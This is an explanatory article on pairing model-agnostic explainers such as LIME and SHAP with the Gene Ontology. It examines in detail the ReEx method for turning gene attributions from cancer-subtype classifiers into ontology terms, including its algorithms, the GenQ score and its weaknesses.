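# Combining model-agnostic explanations with ontologies to describe what a classifier relies on

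## Feature attributions, ontologies and the gap between them

A classifier learns from examples to sort inputs into classes, such as tumour samples into subtypes or photographs by what they show. Many of the most accurate classifiers, such as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, compute their answers in ways that nobody can follow by reading the model. Model-agnostic explanation methods use only the model's inputs and outputs to estimate which parts of an input the answer depends on. An ontology is a formal vocabulary in which specialists record the concepts of their field and the relations between them. Researchers have begun to combine the two because model-agnostic explanations are expressed in terms of the classifier's input features, which often mean little to the people who need the explanation.

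For example, in *Biomarker identification of triple negative breast cancer subtypes using machine learning*, Mohammad, Chandrasekar and colleagues (2026) pooled gene-expression measurements from 807 samples. Of these, 565 came from triple-negative tumours, which lack the three receptors that common breast cancer drugs act on. They grouped those tumours into four subtypes, trained classifiers to recognise the subtypes, and used an explainer called SHAP to see which genes mattered. The four most influential genes for subtype C1 were ADAMTS16, GAGE, C10orf82 and TFF2. High expression of C10orf82 pushed the prediction away from C1, while high expression of the other three pushed it towards C1.

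Most readers can't interpret that list, even if every number behind it is right. The name "C10orf82" indicates little more than the gene's location on chromosome 10. The researchers had to interpret the list themselves, and they suggested, partly from what is known of related genes, that some of the listed genes may help to break down proteins or hold cells together. They also give process names for C1, such as "camera-type eye development". But they derived these from genes whose expression differs between the subtypes, and a gene's expression can differ without the classifier using that gene.

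### Explaining a classifier from its answers

A model-agnostic explainer can submit any input to the classifier and read the output, usually a probability for each class. It has no access to the model's weights, tree structure or training, so the same explainer works for every kind of model. Because all its findings come from comparing outputs, they depend heavily on which altered inputs its designers choose to try.

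LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and explains one prediction at a time. Take a newsgroup post that a classifier has labelled "atheism". LIME splits the post into components that a person can recognise, here single words, and writes it as a string of ones, one for each word. It then makes perturbed copies by switching random selections of words to zero, turns each string back into a text without those words, and records the classifier's probability for "atheism" on every copy. A copy at distance $D$ from the original gets the weight $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off, so copies that keep most of the post count for more. Last, LIME fits a linear model to the weighted results, and the coefficient of each word is its attribution. In symbols, the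 explanation of an input $x$ is

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $z$ a perturbed copy, $z'$ its string of ones and zeros, $\pi_x(z)$ the weight, and $g$ a candidate explanation from a permitted family $G$. The penalty $\Omega(g)$ keeps the explanation short; Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most $K$ non-zero coefficients. For images, the components are super-pixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels that LIME greys out as a whole. For tabular data such as gene expression, switching a feature "off" means replacing its value with a reference value or with one drawn from a suitable distribution, as the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) describes.

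The newsgroup classifier shows how such a list can expose a flaw when people understand the features. The classifier reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, yet LIME traced a prediction to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the "atheism" class. Anyone who reads English can see that these words are a poor basis for the prediction, but if the features were gene symbols, an equally poor basis could be obvious only to a specialist.

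The choice of components also limits what LIME can detect. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Greying out patches one by one cannot reveal that the model relies on the sepia tone, because the tone covers the whole image.

SHAP attaches a different calculation to much the same kind of query. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took over the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players are the input features, and the payoff is the difference between the classifier's output for this input and its average output, which they call the base value. Write $v(S)$ for the output one would expect if only the features in the set $S$ were known. With $F$ as the set of all features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

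$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is what feature $i$ adds when the features in $S$ are already present. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$, so the sum is the average of what $i$ adds over all orderings.

Suppose a classifier gives a sample a probability of 0.2 for some subtype when neither gene A nor gene B is known, 0.5 when only A is known, 0.3 when only B is known, and 0.9 when both are known.

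| Order | Contribution of A | Contribution of B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The two values add up to 0.7, the difference between the base value of 0.2 and the prediction of 0.9. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. A alone raises the prediction by 0.3, and B alone raises it by 0.1. The remaining 0.3 appears only when both are present, and the formula splits it evenly between them. A's attribution of 0.45 therefore includes 0.15 that A cannot produce without B, but the total does not show this.

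Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up feature effects in this way, only the Shapley values combine local accuracy with two further properties. A missing feature must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Exact computation is another matter. Twenty features already have more than a million subsets, and Mohammad and colleagues trained their baseline models on 944 genes. Kernel SHAP, the model-agnostic version that Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates all the values at once by fitting a weighted linear model, as LIME does, but with different weights. For $M$ features, a perturbed copy that keeps $k$ of them gets the weight

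$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

With four features, this rule gives a weight of 1/4 to copies that keep one or three features and 1/8 to copies that keep two. LIME gives more weight to copies closer to the original, whereas this rule gives copies that keep almost no features as much weight as copies that keep almost all of them.

Most classifiers cannot take an input with missing values, so the explainer has to fill in the features it treats as unknown. SHAP's definition uses the average output over values that fit the known features, but Kernel SHAP usually draws the missing values as if features were independent. Genes that work together tend to have correlated expression levels, so some of the profiles given to the classifier may resemble no real tumour.

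LIME and SHAP are local methods. They explain one prediction at a time, and a feature that decides one case may be irrelevant to the next. A global explanation describes the classifier's behaviour over a whole dataset, and a common way to build one is to average local explanations. In *Explainable computational framework for subtype classification and biomarker identification*, Rajan, Biji and colleagues (2026) sorted 592 head and neck tumours into four subtypes and scored each gene $j$ by its mean absolute SHAP value over $N$ samples, $M_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i|\phi_{ij}|$. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative contributions from cancelling out, but the score then doesn't show whether a gene raises or lowers the classifier's output.

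The other way is to train a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the classifier. LIME's linear model is a local surrogate, which imitates the classifier only near one input. A global surrogate, typically a decision tree, is trained on the classifier's outputs for many inputs, and a person reads the tree in place of the classifier. A surrogate's fidelity is how closely it agrees with the classifier, whether or not the classifier is right, so a good surrogate for a bad classifier has high fidelity and low accuracy.

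### What an ontology adds

The Gene Ontology overview defines an ontology as a formal representation of knowledge within a domain, made of classes, or terms, and the relations between them. The Gene Ontology covers what genes do. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports 39,906 terms in the ontology. Of these, 25,699 name biological processes such as DNA replication, 10,155 name molecular functions (the activity of a single gene product or complex), and 4,052 name places in or around the cell.

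The relation "is a" links a term to a broader one. "Hexose biosynthetic process", the making of a class of simple sugars, is a "hexose metabolic process" and also a "monosaccharide biosynthetic process". It has two parents because either the process or the type of sugar can be broadened. A program that replaces terms with broader ones must repeatedly choose between such parents. "Part of" links a component to its whole, as the inner mitochondrial membrane is part of the mitochondrion. The relations also combine, so if A is a B and B is part of C, then A is part of C.

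Annotations link genes to this structure. An annotation is a statement that a gene product has the function, takes part in the process or is found in the location that a term names. It includes a reference and a code for the kind of evidence. Human cytochrome c, for instance, has annotations for oxidoreductase activity, oxidative phosphorylation and the space between the mitochondrial membranes. According to Gene Ontology's *Introduction to GO annotations*, an annotation to a term implies annotation to all its "is a" and "part of" parents. If curators annotate a protein to the inner mitochondrial membrane, a program can infer that it is in the mitochondrion.

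Other relations do not carry an annotation upwards in this way. A gene product that helps regulate glycolysis need not take part in it, and the Gene Ontology documentation on relations warns against inferring that it does, though it adds that some tools still group genes along "regulates" links. A missing annotation also does not mean that a gene lacks the function. Reviewed annotations in the collection that Aleksander and colleagues describe cover 84% of human protein-coding genes, leaving about one in six without any in that set.

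The Gene Ontology's terms are mostly names with links. Some ontologies put more logic into their definitions by using a description logic, a type of formal language that lets programs draw conclusions from recorded statements. *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* (Confalonieri and Guizzardi, 2023) gives an example about a university. Its general statements, known as the TBox, include that all researchers are people with a PhD and that all professors are researchers with tenure. Its facts about individuals, known as the ABox, include that Bob is a researcher, Mike is a professor and Mike supervises Bob. A reasoning program can conclude that Mike has a PhD, although nobody entered that fact.

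The same language can describe sets that have no name of their own. "Person whom some professor supervises" is a class expression, written

$$\mathit{Person}\sqcap\exists\,\mathit{SupervisedBy}.\mathit{Professor}$$

where $\sqcap$ means "and" and $\exists$ means "at least one". Bob falls under it: he is a researcher and therefore a person, and his supervisor is a professor. For explaining classifiers this is a real gain over a fixed list of terms, since a classifier may well divide its inputs along a line for which the field has no word. The Gene Ontology's editors use such reasoning as well, for upkeep. They record one parent for a term together with conditions for membership, and Gene Ontology guidance for editors leaves the rest of the classification to software.

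Broad terms are easy to reach and say little: every process in the Gene Ontology is a "biological process". Information content puts a number on how specific a term is. Stepišnik Perdih, Lavrač and Škrlj (2021), in *Semantic Reasoning from Model-Agnostic Explanations*, define it for a term $t$ as

$$IC(t)=-\log p(t)$$

with $p(t)$ the probability that an entity, here a gene, has an annotation with $t$. Their table of annotations covers 19,412 genes. With natural logarithms, a term that applied to all of them would score 0, a term that applied to 194 would score about 4.6, and a term that applied to a single gene about 9.9. Because annotations carry upwards, a parent always applies to at least as many genes as its child, so information content can only fall or stay level on the way up. The classifier plays no part in the calculation. A term can score high because it is precise, or because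 few people have studied the process, and neither makes it relevant to a prediction.

### Where the ontology can enter

Rajan and colleagues' study shows how close the two kinds of description can come. For the "basal" subtype of head and neck cancer, they ended with ten genes: CASP14, FLG2, DSG1, TGM1, CSTA, SPRR2G, PPL, KRT1, SBSN and KRTDAP. The annotations that were unusually common among the ten included "keratinization" and other terms for the maturing of skin-like tissue. A pathologist learns more from that one word than from the ten symbols. It is less clear how well the word describes the classifier. SHAP supplied the candidates, but the researchers then kept the ten whose proteins were most densely connected in a database of protein interactions. Proteins that interact often belong to the same process, so this filter itself favours a list with a common theme.

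Looking up genes one at a time also leaves many terms to choose from. In the table that Stepišnik Perdih and colleagues used, a gene has 14.82 terms on average, so ten genes would have nearly 150 term assignments, not counting terms higher in the hierarchy. A person or an algorithm has to decide which terms the explanation will use, and existing systems make that decision at different stages.

The earliest point at which an ontology can be used is before the explainer runs. LIME already turns all the pixels in a super-pixel on or off together, and an ontology can define similar groups for other kinds of data. One could replace the expression values of all keratinization genes together, query the classifier, and see how far the probability of "basal" drops. This measures the classifier's response to that group of genes. The label "keratinization" is less certain, because the same genes also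 belong to other groups, and the effect may be due to genes shared with one of them.

Knowledge can also shape the surrogate. LIME's formula leaves the family $G$ and the penalty $\Omega$ open, and someone building a decision tree has similar freedom. They can favor questions about general concepts over narrow ones, or use stated facts about which combinations of inputs are possible. These choices may make the tree easier to read but less faithful to the classifier, and the loss can be measured by comparing fidelity with and without them.

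An ontology can also be applied to an existing explanation. ReEx, a system by Stepišnik Perdih and colleagues, takes computed SHAP values, looks up the ontology terms for the highest-ranking genes and replaces those terms with broader ones. This works with any explainer that scores features and needs no further queries to the classifier. Without further queries, however, the result is not checked against the classifier's behaviour. If an important gene takes part in two processes, the annotations and the generalization rule determine which one appears in the explanation.

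## ReEx: generalizing SHAP values with the Gene Ontology

Stepišnik Perdih and colleagues presented ReEx, short for "Reasoning from Explanations", at an IEEE symposium in January 2021 and released the code as a Python library. It makes a good first case because it does little besides generalization. ReEx takes the important genes from SHAP and the vocabulary from the Gene Ontology, and adds a rule for how far up the ontology to move each term. The output is a short list of terms for each class.

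ReEx applies semantic data mining to a classifier's feature attributions. In semantic data mining, a program searches data for patterns and uses an ontology to describe them. Lavrač and Škrlj had already worked in this field on CBSSD, a system that used ontologies to describe structures in complex networks. With NetSDM, Lavrač and other colleagues explored how much of an ontology is redundant when a program learns rules from it. ReEx also borrows loosely from the "least general generalization" in logic-based machine learning, which is the narrowest description that covers everything it has to cover.

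### From expression values to starting terms

The Breast A dataset has 98 tumours, 1,213 genes and three subtypes. Before a classifier is trained, ReEx computes each gene's mutual information with the class, which measures how much the gene's expression by itself reveals about a tumour's subtype, and keeps the top $k$ genes. Stepišnik Perdih and colleagues set $k$ to 100 or 5,000 in their experiments. With $k$ at 100, the Breast A classifier never receives the other 1,113 genes. They chose the measure for speed and call it "myopic". Because it scores genes one at a time, ReEx can discard a gene that helps only in combination with another.

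ReEx then divides the samples into ten parts. It trains the classifier on nine of them, runs Kernel SHAP on every sample in the tenth, and repeats this until each sample has been a test case once. For Breast A, this produces ten classifiers, each trained on 88 or 89 tumours and explained on the remaining nine or ten. Sensibly, ReEx never explains a classifier on tumours used to train it. But the final explanation describes all ten classifiers together, and a model that a researcher later trains on all 98 tumours is not one of them.

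Next come the averages. For each class $C$ and each gene $i$, ReEx averages the gene's SHAP values over the set $N_C$ of samples from that class that the classifier got right. The experiments used absolute values, so the score is

$$\bar\phi_i^{\,C}=\frac{1}{|N_C|}\sum_{s\in N_C}|\phi_{is}|$$

This is the mean absolute SHAP value that Rajan and colleagues used for head and neck tumours, computed separately for each class and without the misclassified samples. Leaving those out keeps misclassified tumours from affecting a class's description, but it also means ReEx cannot help explain the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier mislabels a fifth of the tumours because of an irrelevant gene, that gene may not appear on the list.

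ReEx picks the important genes for each class by lowering a threshold until at least $n$ genes score above it. The experiments used $n = 10$ and a step size of 0.975. If each step multiplies the threshold by 0.975, as seems likely, the threshold takes about 28 steps to halve, which is gradual enough that the list rarely has many more than ten genes.

Finally, ReEx replaces each gene with all its Gene Ontology terms. Ten genes yield nearly 150 starting terms for each class, or somewhat fewer if genes share terms. ReEx no longer uses the SHAP values after this step, so the tenth gene on the list counts as much as the first. But a well-studied gene with forty annotations contributes more terms than an obscure one with two. A gene without annotations drops out of the explanation, however much the classifier depends on it. The largest dataset in the experiments has 20,531 features and the annotation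 table covers 19,412 genes, so if every feature is a different gene, more than a thousand are missing from the table.

### Selective staircase

The starting terms are too many and too narrow to read, so ReEx replaces them with more general terms from the ontology. This generalization needs a limit, because every path upwards ends at a root such as "biological process", which describes all classes equally well. ReEx therefore generalizes a class's term only as long as it does not cover too many of the other classes' starting terms.

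For a class $C$ and a candidate term $a$, the quantity to watch is

$$r_C(a)=\frac{\text{starting terms of other classes that lie below } a}{\text{all starting terms of other classes}}$$

Selective staircase, the faster of ReEx's two algorithms, works in rounds. In each round, it computes $r_C$ for every parent of a class's current terms. If the ratio is no higher than a user-set threshold, the parent replaces its children in that class's set of terms. The rounds continue until no class's set changes. A broader term covers everything that its narrower terms cover, so its ratio is never lower than theirs. Once the algorithm has rejected a term, it therefore does not need to test any of the broader terms above it.

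Stepišnik Perdih and colleagues illustrate this with a toy graph. Term 0 is the root, and terms 1, 2 and 3 are its children. Term 4 lies below 1, terms 5 and 6 below 2, and term 8 below 3. The green class starts with {4}, and the red class starts with {5, 6, 8}. The threshold is 0, so an accepted term may not cover any starting term of the other class.

In the first round, the green class's term 4 has the parent 1. None of the red terms lies below 1, so 1 replaces 4. For the red class, 2 replaces both 5 and 6, and 3 replaces 8. The sets are now {1} and {2, 3}. In the second round, the only parent left is 0. All three red starting terms and the single green starting term lie below it, so the ratio is 3/3 for green and 1/1 for red. The algorithm rejects 0 for both classes and stops.

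When a term has several parents, this rule also determines which of them can replace it. For example, "hexose biosynthetic process" can be generalized to "hexose metabolic process" or to "monosaccharide biosynthetic process". Suppose an important gene for one tumour subtype is annotated with making hexoses, and an important gene for another subtype with breaking them down. Both activities are kinds of hexose metabolism, so the first parent fails when the threshold is 0. The second passes unless another starting term rules it out, and the explanation for the first subtype then mentions making monosaccharides. This choice depends only on where the other classes' terms lie in the ontology, so it isn't evidence that the classifier treats the gene as part of one broader process rather than the other.

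The experiments also used thresholds of 0.2 and 0.4, which are looser than they look. With three classes and about 150 starting terms each, the other two classes have about 300 starting terms in total, so a threshold of 0.2 admits a term that covers up to 60 of them, even if it covers only one starting term of the class it is supposed to describe. One summary sentence in the paper is also consistent with a stricter ratio, the share of other classes' terms among all the starting terms below the candidate, but the fuller description of the algorithm gives the formula above.

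### Ancestry

The other algorithm, Ancestry, never moves a term on its own. For each term in a class's set, it draws another term from the same set at random and finds their lowest common ancestor, the nearest term that stands above both. The depth $d$ of the step is the shorter of the two distances to that ancestor. With a weight $w$ that the user sets, Ancestry accepts the ancestor $a$ if

$$\frac{r_C(a)}{d\cdot w}-\frac12<0,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad r_C(a)<\frac{d\cdot w}{2}$$

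After going through the whole set, the method removes the terms that led to an accepted ancestor and starts again. It stops when a round changes nothing. Stepišnik Perdih and colleagues suggest that working in pairs makes the method more robust to noise, because a single stray term cannot move up the ontology by itself, but also less flexible.

On the toy graph they set the weight to 0.000001. At a depth of 1 the ratio must then be below 0.0000005, which in practice means zero. The green class has only one term, so it stays at {4}. For the red class the outcome depends on the draw. If 5 and 6 are paired, their lowest common ancestor, 2, covers no green term, so it replaces them. In the next round the lowest common ancestor of 2 and 8 is the root, which Ancestry rejects, and the result is {2, 8}. But if 5 and 6 both draw 8, the lowest common ancestor of each pair is the root. Ancestry rejects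 both pairs, nothing changes, and the run ends with {5, 6, 8}. If every draw is equally likely, this happens in one run out of four.

| | Green class | Red class |
|---|---|---|
| Starting terms | {4} | {5, 6, 8} |
| Selective staircase | {1} | {2, 3} |
| Ancestry, if 5 and 6 form a pair | {4} | {2, 8} |
| Ancestry, if 5 and 6 both draw 8 | {4} | {5, 6, 8} |

Two people who run Ancestry on the same classifier with the same settings can therefore get different explanations. With 150 starting terms, a round without any success is less likely at first, but it becomes more likely as the set shrinks and fewer acceptable pairs remain. A user could run the algorithm many times and keep the terms that usually appear. Requiring several failed rounds before stopping would also help.

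The weight makes the acceptance rule more lenient for more distant ancestors. An ancestor four steps away may cover four times as large a share of the other classes' terms as one a single step away. This suits an algorithm that has to make long jumps, but beyond some distance the limit exceeds 1, and the rule accepts every ancestor because no share can be larger than 1.

| Weight in the experiments | Ratio must be below, at depth 1 | Depth from which every common ancestor passes |
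|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.0000005 | more than 2 million |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 |

With a weight of 3, one of the four the researchers tried, the other classes no longer limit merging. Any two terms with a common ancestor can merge into it, even if it is the root.

### GenQ, a score for generality

To compare the algorithms, Stepišnik Perdih and colleagues introduce a measure that they call GenQ. For a set of terms $T$ in an ontology $O$,

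$$\mathrm{GenQ}(T)=1-\frac{\sum_{t\in T}\log p(t)}{|T|\cdot \mathrm{NrO}},\qquad \mathrm{NrO}=-\max_{t\in O} IC(t)\approx\log\frac{1}{|O|}$$

Here $p(t)$ is again the probability that a gene is annotated with $t$. The logarithms in the numerator and denominator are both negative, so the fraction is positive. It equals the average information content of the terms in $T$ divided by the highest information content in the ontology. GenQ is 1 minus this fraction, so it approaches 0 for the most specific terms and reaches 1 for the most general.

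ReEx used a copy of the Gene Ontology with 44,700 terms, and the natural logarithm of 1/44,700 is −10.71. For a single term with $p=0.01$, the logarithm is −4.61, the quotient is 0.43, and GenQ is 0.57.

| $p(t)$ | Genes with the term, out of 19,412 | GenQ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the root) | 19,412 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | about 1,941 | 0.78 |
| 0.01 | about 194 | 0.57 |
| 0.001 | about 19 | 0.35 |
| 1/19,412 | 1 | 0.08 |

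The value in the last row differs from 0 only because the approximation uses the number of terms instead of the rarest term's information content, 9.87, which would be exact. With 9.87, the term at $p=0.01$ gets 0.53 and the last row gets 0. The order of the terms stays the same.

An explanation that consists only of the root gets the best possible GenQ score. "This subtype depends on biological process" scores 1.00, and so does the same sentence about every other subtype. The formula doesn't use the classifier, the SHAP values or the difference between classes. GenQ, although Stepišnik Perdih and colleagues argue that it suits the task better than information content, is average information content reversed and rescaled, so for any one ontology the two measures always rank explanations in opposite order.

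Averaging can also mislead. Suppose a class has three terms with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.001, which give a GenQ of 0.64. If an algorithm merges the first two into a common parent with a probability of 0.15 and leaves the third unchanged, GenQ falls to 0.59, even though every gene's description is at least as general as before. GenQ falls because the narrow term now makes up half of the set instead of a third.

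### Nine datasets of gene expression

The researchers tried both algorithms on nine datasets in which a classifier has to recognise a type of tissue or tumour.

| Dataset | Samples | Genes | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLBCL A | 141 | 661 | 3 |
| DLBCL B | 180 | 661 | 3 |
| DLBCL C | 58 | 3,795 | 4 |
| DLBCL D | 129 | 3,795 | 4 |
| Breast A | 98 | 1,213 | 3 |
| Breast B | 49 | 1,213 | 4 |
| Multi A | 103 | 5,565 | 4 |
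| Multi B | 32 | 5,565 | 4 |
| TCGA | 801 | 20,531 | 5 |

DLBCL stands for diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, a cancer of white blood cells, and TCGA for The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of tumour data. Most of the datasets are small. Multi B has 32 samples across four classes, so each of its ten test parts holds three or four samples, and the average SHAP value for a class is computed from about eight samples, or fewer if the classifier got some wrong. The paper doesn't report accuracy for any classifier, so it is hard to judge how many samples each average includes.

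On each dataset they trained gradient boosting and random forests, which combine many decision trees, and support vector machines, which separate classes by a boundary with the widest possible margin. They combined these with the two values of $k$, three thresholds for Selective staircase (0, 0.2 and 0.4) and four weights for Ancestry (0.000001, 0.3, 0.6 and 3). This gives 378 combinations across the nine datasets, though the researchers count around 500. The larger $k$ often made no difference, because six of the datasets have fewer than 5,000 genes.

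The baseline was the direct mapping, which is the set of starting terms before any generalization. Ancestry consistently produced a higher GenQ than this baseline, while Selective staircase did so less reliably. Both algorithms left markedly fewer terms than the direct mapping. As expected, terms moved further up the ontology when the threshold or the weight was looser. Looser settings also raised GenQ for Ancestry but could lower it for Selective staircase.

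That last result looks odd, since a higher term should be more general. Stepišnik Perdih and colleagues write that a score below the baseline could mean that an algorithm was making terms more specific, but neither algorithm can do that, because both only replace a term with one above it. The averaging effect is a more likely cause. Selective staircase can merge several fairly general terms into one while some narrow terms stay unchanged because the threshold forbids their parent. The narrow terms then count for more in the average. Selective staircase can also replace one term with several parents, which again changes the terms' relative weights.

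Ancestry's better record is also less impressive than it sounds, because one of its four weights removes the check on other classes altogether, and GenQ rewards the broad terms that this lets through. The researchers offer a more favorable explanation, which is that pairing already constrains the algorithm enough for a loose weight to do no harm. Counting how many of the final terms appear for more than one class at each weight could distinguish the two explanations, since terms near the root would appear for every class.

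The reduction in the number of terms is a solid and useful result, because 150 terms per class are too many to read. The experiment gives much less support to the paper's conclusions. The abstract calls the new explanations "more informative" than direct mappings, but a higher GenQ means lower information content, so in the technical sense they are less informative. The conclusion adds that both algorithms outperform the generalization that enrichment analysis usually uses. But the researchers compared them only with the mapping, and never tested whether a term is unusually common among the selected genes, as enrichment analysis does. They also did not measure fidelity, which would require comparing the terms with the classifier's behaviour.

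### An explanation of two breast cancer subtypes

The paper prints one example of ReEx's output, for two of the three subtypes in Breast A. It lists the most general terms for each:

| Subtype 1 | Subtype 2 |
|---|---|
| protein homodimerization activity | protein homodimerization activity |
| protein heterodimerization activity | ATP binding |
| ubiquitin protein ligase binding | neutrophil degranulation |
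| magnesium ion binding | DNA-binding transcription activator activity, RNA polymerase II-specific |
| calmodulin binding | detection of chemical stimulus involved in sensory perception of smell |

Stepišnik Perdih and colleagues write each list as a logical rule, with the subtype on the left and the terms joined by "and" on the right. Readers cannot classify a new tumour by checking these conditions, as they normally could with a logical rule. Every tumour in the dataset has measurements for the same genes, and those genes have the same annotations in every tumour, so "magnesium ion binding" cannot be true of one tumour and false of another. The rule is a list of headings under which some influential genes fall. For the same reason, nobody can measure its fidelity by applying it to samples and comparing the results with the classifier's predictions.

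Only two of the ten entries, neutrophil degranulation and the detection of smells, are biological processes, although the researchers say that the terms give direct insight into the biological processes behind each class. The other eight are molecular functions, which describe what a single protein or complex can do, such as bind a magnesium ion or pair with an identical protein (homodimerization). Proteins with quite different jobs in the cell can share such a function, so a cancer researcher learns very little about a tumour from reading that a classifier recognises its subtype by "magnesium ion binding".

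"Protein homodimerization activity" appears for both subtypes. According to the researchers, one term can belong to several classes if the generalization was loose enough. The algorithms' design also allows this to happen another way. ReEx checks a term against the other classes only when it considers moving up to it, so it never checks the starting terms. If important genes for both subtypes have a direct annotation for homodimerization, the term starts in both sets. A threshold of 0 is meant to prevent such overlap, but here it keeps the term in both sets, because every parent of the term covers a starting term of the other class and so cannot replace it.

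The entry about smell is stranger, because breast tumours do not detect odours. Most likely, one of the influential genes belongs to the large family of smell receptor genes, and ReEx passed on its annotation. The classifier may well have used that gene, either for good reasons or because of chance patterns in 98 tumours. But the annotation describes what the gene's product does in the nose, while the classifier only had a measurement of the gene's activity in breast tissue. Reporting that the classifier relies on a smell receptor gene could be accurate and a useful warning, but the output contains only the false claim that it relies on the detection of smells.

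ReEx's explanations also don't show the direction of the genes' effects. ReEx averages absolute SHAP values, so C10orf82 and ADAMTS16, which had opposite effects for subtype C1 in Mohammad and colleagues' study, would contribute their terms to the same set. "Calmodulin binding" under Subtype 1 could therefore mean that the relevant genes are unusually active in those tumours, or unusually quiet. Averaging signed values would keep some of this information, though it can hide a gene whose effects cancel out across samples. A simple improvement would be to keep two lists for each class, one for genes whose high expression raises the output and one for the rest.

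### Genes that the acceptance rule leaves out

A more basic problem is that ReEx ignores the genes that the classifier does not use. Suppose that one important gene for a subtype is annotated with a process that involves 199 other genes. The classifier received all 200 expression values but gave those 199 almost no weight. If none of the important genes for the other subtypes belongs to the process, the ratio $r_C$ is 0 and both algorithms treat the term as acceptable. Another term might cover only twelve genes, six of which are among the subtype's ten most important. If its ratio is also 0, the output does not distinguish the two terms.

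The claim that the classifier relies on a process is well supported in the second case, but in the first, 199 genes are evidence against it. The acceptance rule cannot take this into account, because it counts only the starting terms of other classes, and those come from a handful of genes. In the TCGA dataset, five classes with about ten genes each give at most 50 or so genes. The remaining 20,000 have no influence on which terms ReEx accepts, whether the classifier ignored them or never received them. When $k$ is 100, the pruning step removes more than 99% of TCGA's genes before training, so a term in the explanation may cover hundreds of genes that could not have affected any prediction.

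In the toy graph, too, one could add fifty more terms below term 2, all belonging to genes with no importance for either class, and Selective staircase would still replace terms 5 and 6 with term 2.

The generality of a ReEx explanation therefore depends heavily on the minimum number of genes per class, a setting that has nothing to do with biology. ReEx generalizes a term until it meets too many starting terms of other classes. If the user raises the minimum from ten genes per class to twenty, there are more starting terms, and with a threshold of 0 generalization stops sooner. The explanation becomes narrower even though the classifier and its SHAP values haven't changed. Conversely, when the other classes have few important genes, ReEx can generalize the term of a single gene to a very broad process that the classifier otherwise ignores.

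Checking the other classes favours terms that distinguish one subtype from another, which is what a reader wants from a description of classes. But a distinctive term may not represent what the classifier uses. To establish that it does, ReEx would have to compare the important genes under the term with all the genes under it that the classifier could have used.

### Following "regulates" upwards

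ReEx finds a term's parents by following five relations: "is a", "part of", "regulates", "positively regulates" and "negatively regulates". The researchers included all five to see how well the method works without human intervention.

The Gene Ontology's documentation on relations describes only two of these five, "is a" and "part of", as safe for grouping annotations. It allows tools to group genes along "regulates" links as well, which it says may be useful for gene-set enrichment if users understand that the groups then include genes whose processes are only causally related to the term.

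Another Gene Ontology page, *Download the ontology*, partly supports ReEx's approach. It recommends a version called go-basic for most annotation tools and states that with this version annotations can "safely be propagated up the graph". Go-basic contains exactly the five relations that ReEx uses, so someone who follows this advice would write a program much like ReEx. This page and the earlier one are compatible if "safely" is meant in a limited sense. *Download the ontology* contrasts go-basic with a fuller version whose additional relations, such as "has part", can create cycles and so are not all safe to follow. In go-basic every upward path ends, and each gene that a program gathers under a term has some connection to that term, though the gene may not take part in the process the term describes.

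When the Gene Ontology added "regulates" links between molecular functions, its *Overview of Function-Process regulates links* already warned about tools that ignore the type of relation. For example, "calcium channel regulator activity" regulates "calcium channel activity". If a tool lumps the two together, a search for calcium channels also returns proteins that control such channels and may not be channels themselves. Selective staircase lumps terms together this way whenever it accepts a parent through a "regulates" link, because it then deletes the narrower term, and the word "regulator" disappears from the explanation.

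The "negatively regulates" relation is a bigger problem, especially in combination with absolute SHAP values. For example, a gene whose product stops cells from dividing is annotated with the negative regulation of cell division, and ReEx can climb from there to "cell division". If the classifier assigns tumours to a subtype when this gene is highly active, the explanation for the subtype would mention cell division. Most readers would then picture fast-growing tumours, although the classifier has picked out tumours in which a gene that inhibits division is highly active. Following the relation has reversed the biological meaning, and readers can't tell because absolute SHAP values have no sign.

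It is unknown how often this happens in practice, because the paper does not break down the generalization steps by relation or compare results with and without the "regulates" links. Users can avoid the problem fairly easily, since ReEx works with any set of relations. They could restrict it to "is a" and "part of", though this would leave fewer common ancestors and so probably more terms in the output. They could also keep all five relations and word the result more cautiously, as "cell division or its regulation".

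### Whether experts find the terms useful

Stepišnik Perdih and colleagues claim that a domain expert can verify a ReEx explanation "within seconds", whereas a list of gene names may force the expert to search the literature. The need for a literature search is plausible, but the claim about speed is untested because the paper reports no evaluation by experts. It is also unclear what an expert would be verifying. A biologist can quickly judge whether "neutrophil degranulation" makes sense for a type of breast cancer, since neutrophils are white blood cells that enter many tumours, but can't tell from knowledge of biology whether the classifier used that process. Experts might approve a term because it fits what they know about the disease, even when it appears in the explanation because of a single gene.

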